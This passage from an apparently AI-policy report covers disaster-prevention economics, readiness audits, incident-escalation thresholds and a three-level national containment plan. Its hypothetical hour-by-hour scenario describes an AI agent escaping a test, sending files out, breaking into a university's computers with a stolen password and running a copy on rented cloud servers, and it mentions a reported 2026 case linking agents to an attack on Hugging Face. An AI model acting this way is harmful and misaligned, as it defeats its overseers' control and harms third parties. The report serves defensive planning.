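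extra spending = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $7.37 in prevented damage per dollar within a single term. Flood defenses and similar projects keep working after the term ends, but they wear out, and later benefits are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 percent wear and 4 percent interest a year and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar.

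That figure is an average for natural disasters, so it is weak evidence of the return on an AI emergency team. Further spending would probably return less per dollar than the average, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, the federal government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and kept that view when told it would mean higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. The sample was not random, and supporting prevention in a survey is easy. But state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests the support is real.

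Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents value prevention, so politicians may see no reason to publicize what they have done. Publishing the results of a readiness test would give voters something to reward or punish. This would work best soon after an incident. Polls cited by Healy and Malhotra found that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there called flood protection the top concern.

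### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can test readiness by reviewing documents, making phone calls and running drills. Each question below comes from a failure in at least one of the cases.

| Question | Evidence that would pass | A failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides at 3 a.m.? | A duty list with a named deputy, and someone who answers an unannounced call | "We would convene a meeting" |
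| Under which law? | The exact section, and a draft order that a lawyer has checked | "Existing powers should be sufficient" |
| On what evidence? | A written threshold, and the name of whoever will see the data first | "We would judge each case on its merits" |
| Who carries out the order? | Trained staff who complete the task in a drill | "The company would handle that" |
| How does the order reach them? | A test message, with the time each recipient took to confirm it | An email address that someone checks once a day |
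| With whose money? | An account, and an official who can spend from it that night | "We would ask the finance ministry" |
| What must happen before restarting? | Written conditions, including an explanation of the cause | "When the fault is fixed" |
| When did you last rehearse this? | A dated report, with an owner and deadline for each problem | "We accepted all the recommendations" |

The auditor should not average the results. If the first six items each work nine times out of ten and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all six work is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. An institution could therefore score 90 percent on every item and still fail in almost half of all emergencies. The Global Health Security Index combined many scores into one and did not predict how countries fared in 2020.

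Thresholds need a separate check, because a clearly written threshold can still miss important incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents, some of them partly constructed. Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for an alert, and three were dismissed. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an obvious link to AI.

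Gomez and colleagues also found weaknesses in existing laws. Most triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer whose model has been stolen may never learn what the thief did with it. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Most AI laws also assess each incident separately, so a series of small failures with the same cause may never reach the threshold. European financial rules require banks to count related computer failures as one incident.

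An auditor can check for these weaknesses by applying a threshold to past incidents and noting when it would have been met. Someone other than the threshold's author should choose the incidents, because it is easy to write a threshold that fits incidents you already know about. Nobody has yet shown that institutions that pass such a test do better in real emergencies. Institutions could also learn to pass it without becoming better prepared, though unannounced drills make that harder.

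### A one-page plan

The following plan is for an invented national AI authority. It uses the two-stage trigger from Bangladesh, in which a weak signal starts cheap preparations and a stronger one starts the main response.

| | Level 1: Prepare | Level 2: Restrict | Level 3: Contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI system reaches an outside network without permission, or its developer cannot explain a severe alert within 30 minutes | An AI system enters another organization's computers without permission, or two Level 1 events with the same cause occur within 30 days | An AI system is still running outside its developer's control one hour after a Level 2 order |
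| Action | Developer saves all records; authority wakes its technical team and asks other developers about similar activity | Developer pauses the model and cuts its internet access; authority warns affected organizations | Cloud companies suspend the accounts running the system |
| Who decides | Duty officer | Director, or the deputy if the director does not answer within 30 minutes | Technology minister, or the minister on duty after 15 minutes |
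| Deadline for deciding | 30 minutes after the developer's report | 1 hour after the threshold is met | 1 hour after the threshold is met |
| Order expires | After 72 hours | After 7 days | After 48 hours, unless a court extends it |

The rest of the page would cite the law behind each order and name an emergency fund from which the director could spend up to $1 million without further approval. Developers would have to report Level 1 events immediately. A paused model could restart only after its developer had explained what happened and an outside team had tested the repair. The authority would rehearse the plan every six months. The plan would expire on December 31, 2027, unless the legislature renewed it after reading an independent review.

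Level 1 will produce many false alarms, which the cost-loss rule allows because the step takes few resources and stops nothing. Level 3 can hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, so it needs stronger evidence, a more senior decision-maker and a shorter time limit.

### An incident hour by hour

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a developer's test early on a Saturday morning.

| Time | Event | Plan |
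|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | A monitor reports that the agent may be sending files to an outside address | Developer has 30 minutes to explain |
| 1:30 | Staff cannot explain the alert and call the authority | Level 1 threshold met |
| 1:50 | Duty officer orders the developer to save its records and wakes the technical team | Level 1 order, 10 minutes early |
| 3:00 | Developer finds that the agent has entered a university's computers with a stolen password | Level 2 threshold met |
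| 3:05 | Duty officer calls the director, who does not answer | 30-minute wait begins |
| 3:45 | Deputy signs the order, and the duty officer warns the university | Level 2 order, 15 minutes early |
| 4:30 | Developer has paused the model, but the university discovers that a copy is running on rented cloud servers | Level 3 threshold not yet met |
| 4:45 | The copy is still running | Level 3 threshold met |
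| 5:25 | Minister on duty signs the order | Level 3 order, 20 minutes early |
| 6:10 | Cloud company suspends the accounts | Copy stops running |

The authority met every deadline, but the agent and its copy were still active for up to five hours and ten minutes. The run also exposes two faults that an exercise could reveal at almost no cost. First, the authority lost 30 minutes waiting for the director, so the duty officer should call the director and the deputy at the same time. Second, everyone knew at 4:30 that a copy was running outside the developer's control, but they had to wait another 15 minutes under the rule. Level 3 should apply as soon as anyone finds such a copy.

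The plan might have helped in July 2026. OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 5 involved the same internal software service. If the company had reported both as severe alerts it could not explain, they would have met the Level 2 threshold six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the plan's thresholds were chosen with that incident in mind, so this is weak evidence in their favor. OpenAI might also have decided that neither alert was severe.

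The plan could fail entirely against a faster system. An agent that needed only 20 minutes to do its damage would finish before the developer had to call anyone. Only an automatic cutoff inside the developer's systems could stop it in time, and the authority's role would be to test that cutoff beforehand.

Attribution could also fail. In this example the developer recognized its own agent within two hours, while OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. When a victim reports an attack first, the authority may not know which developer to order to pause. An open-weight model may have no developer who can stop it. The plan does not cover that case, because Level 3 depends on an earlier order to a developer. A revised plan would let the minister go directly to the cloud companies when a victim can show where the attack is coming from, even if nobody yet knows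 whose model it is.
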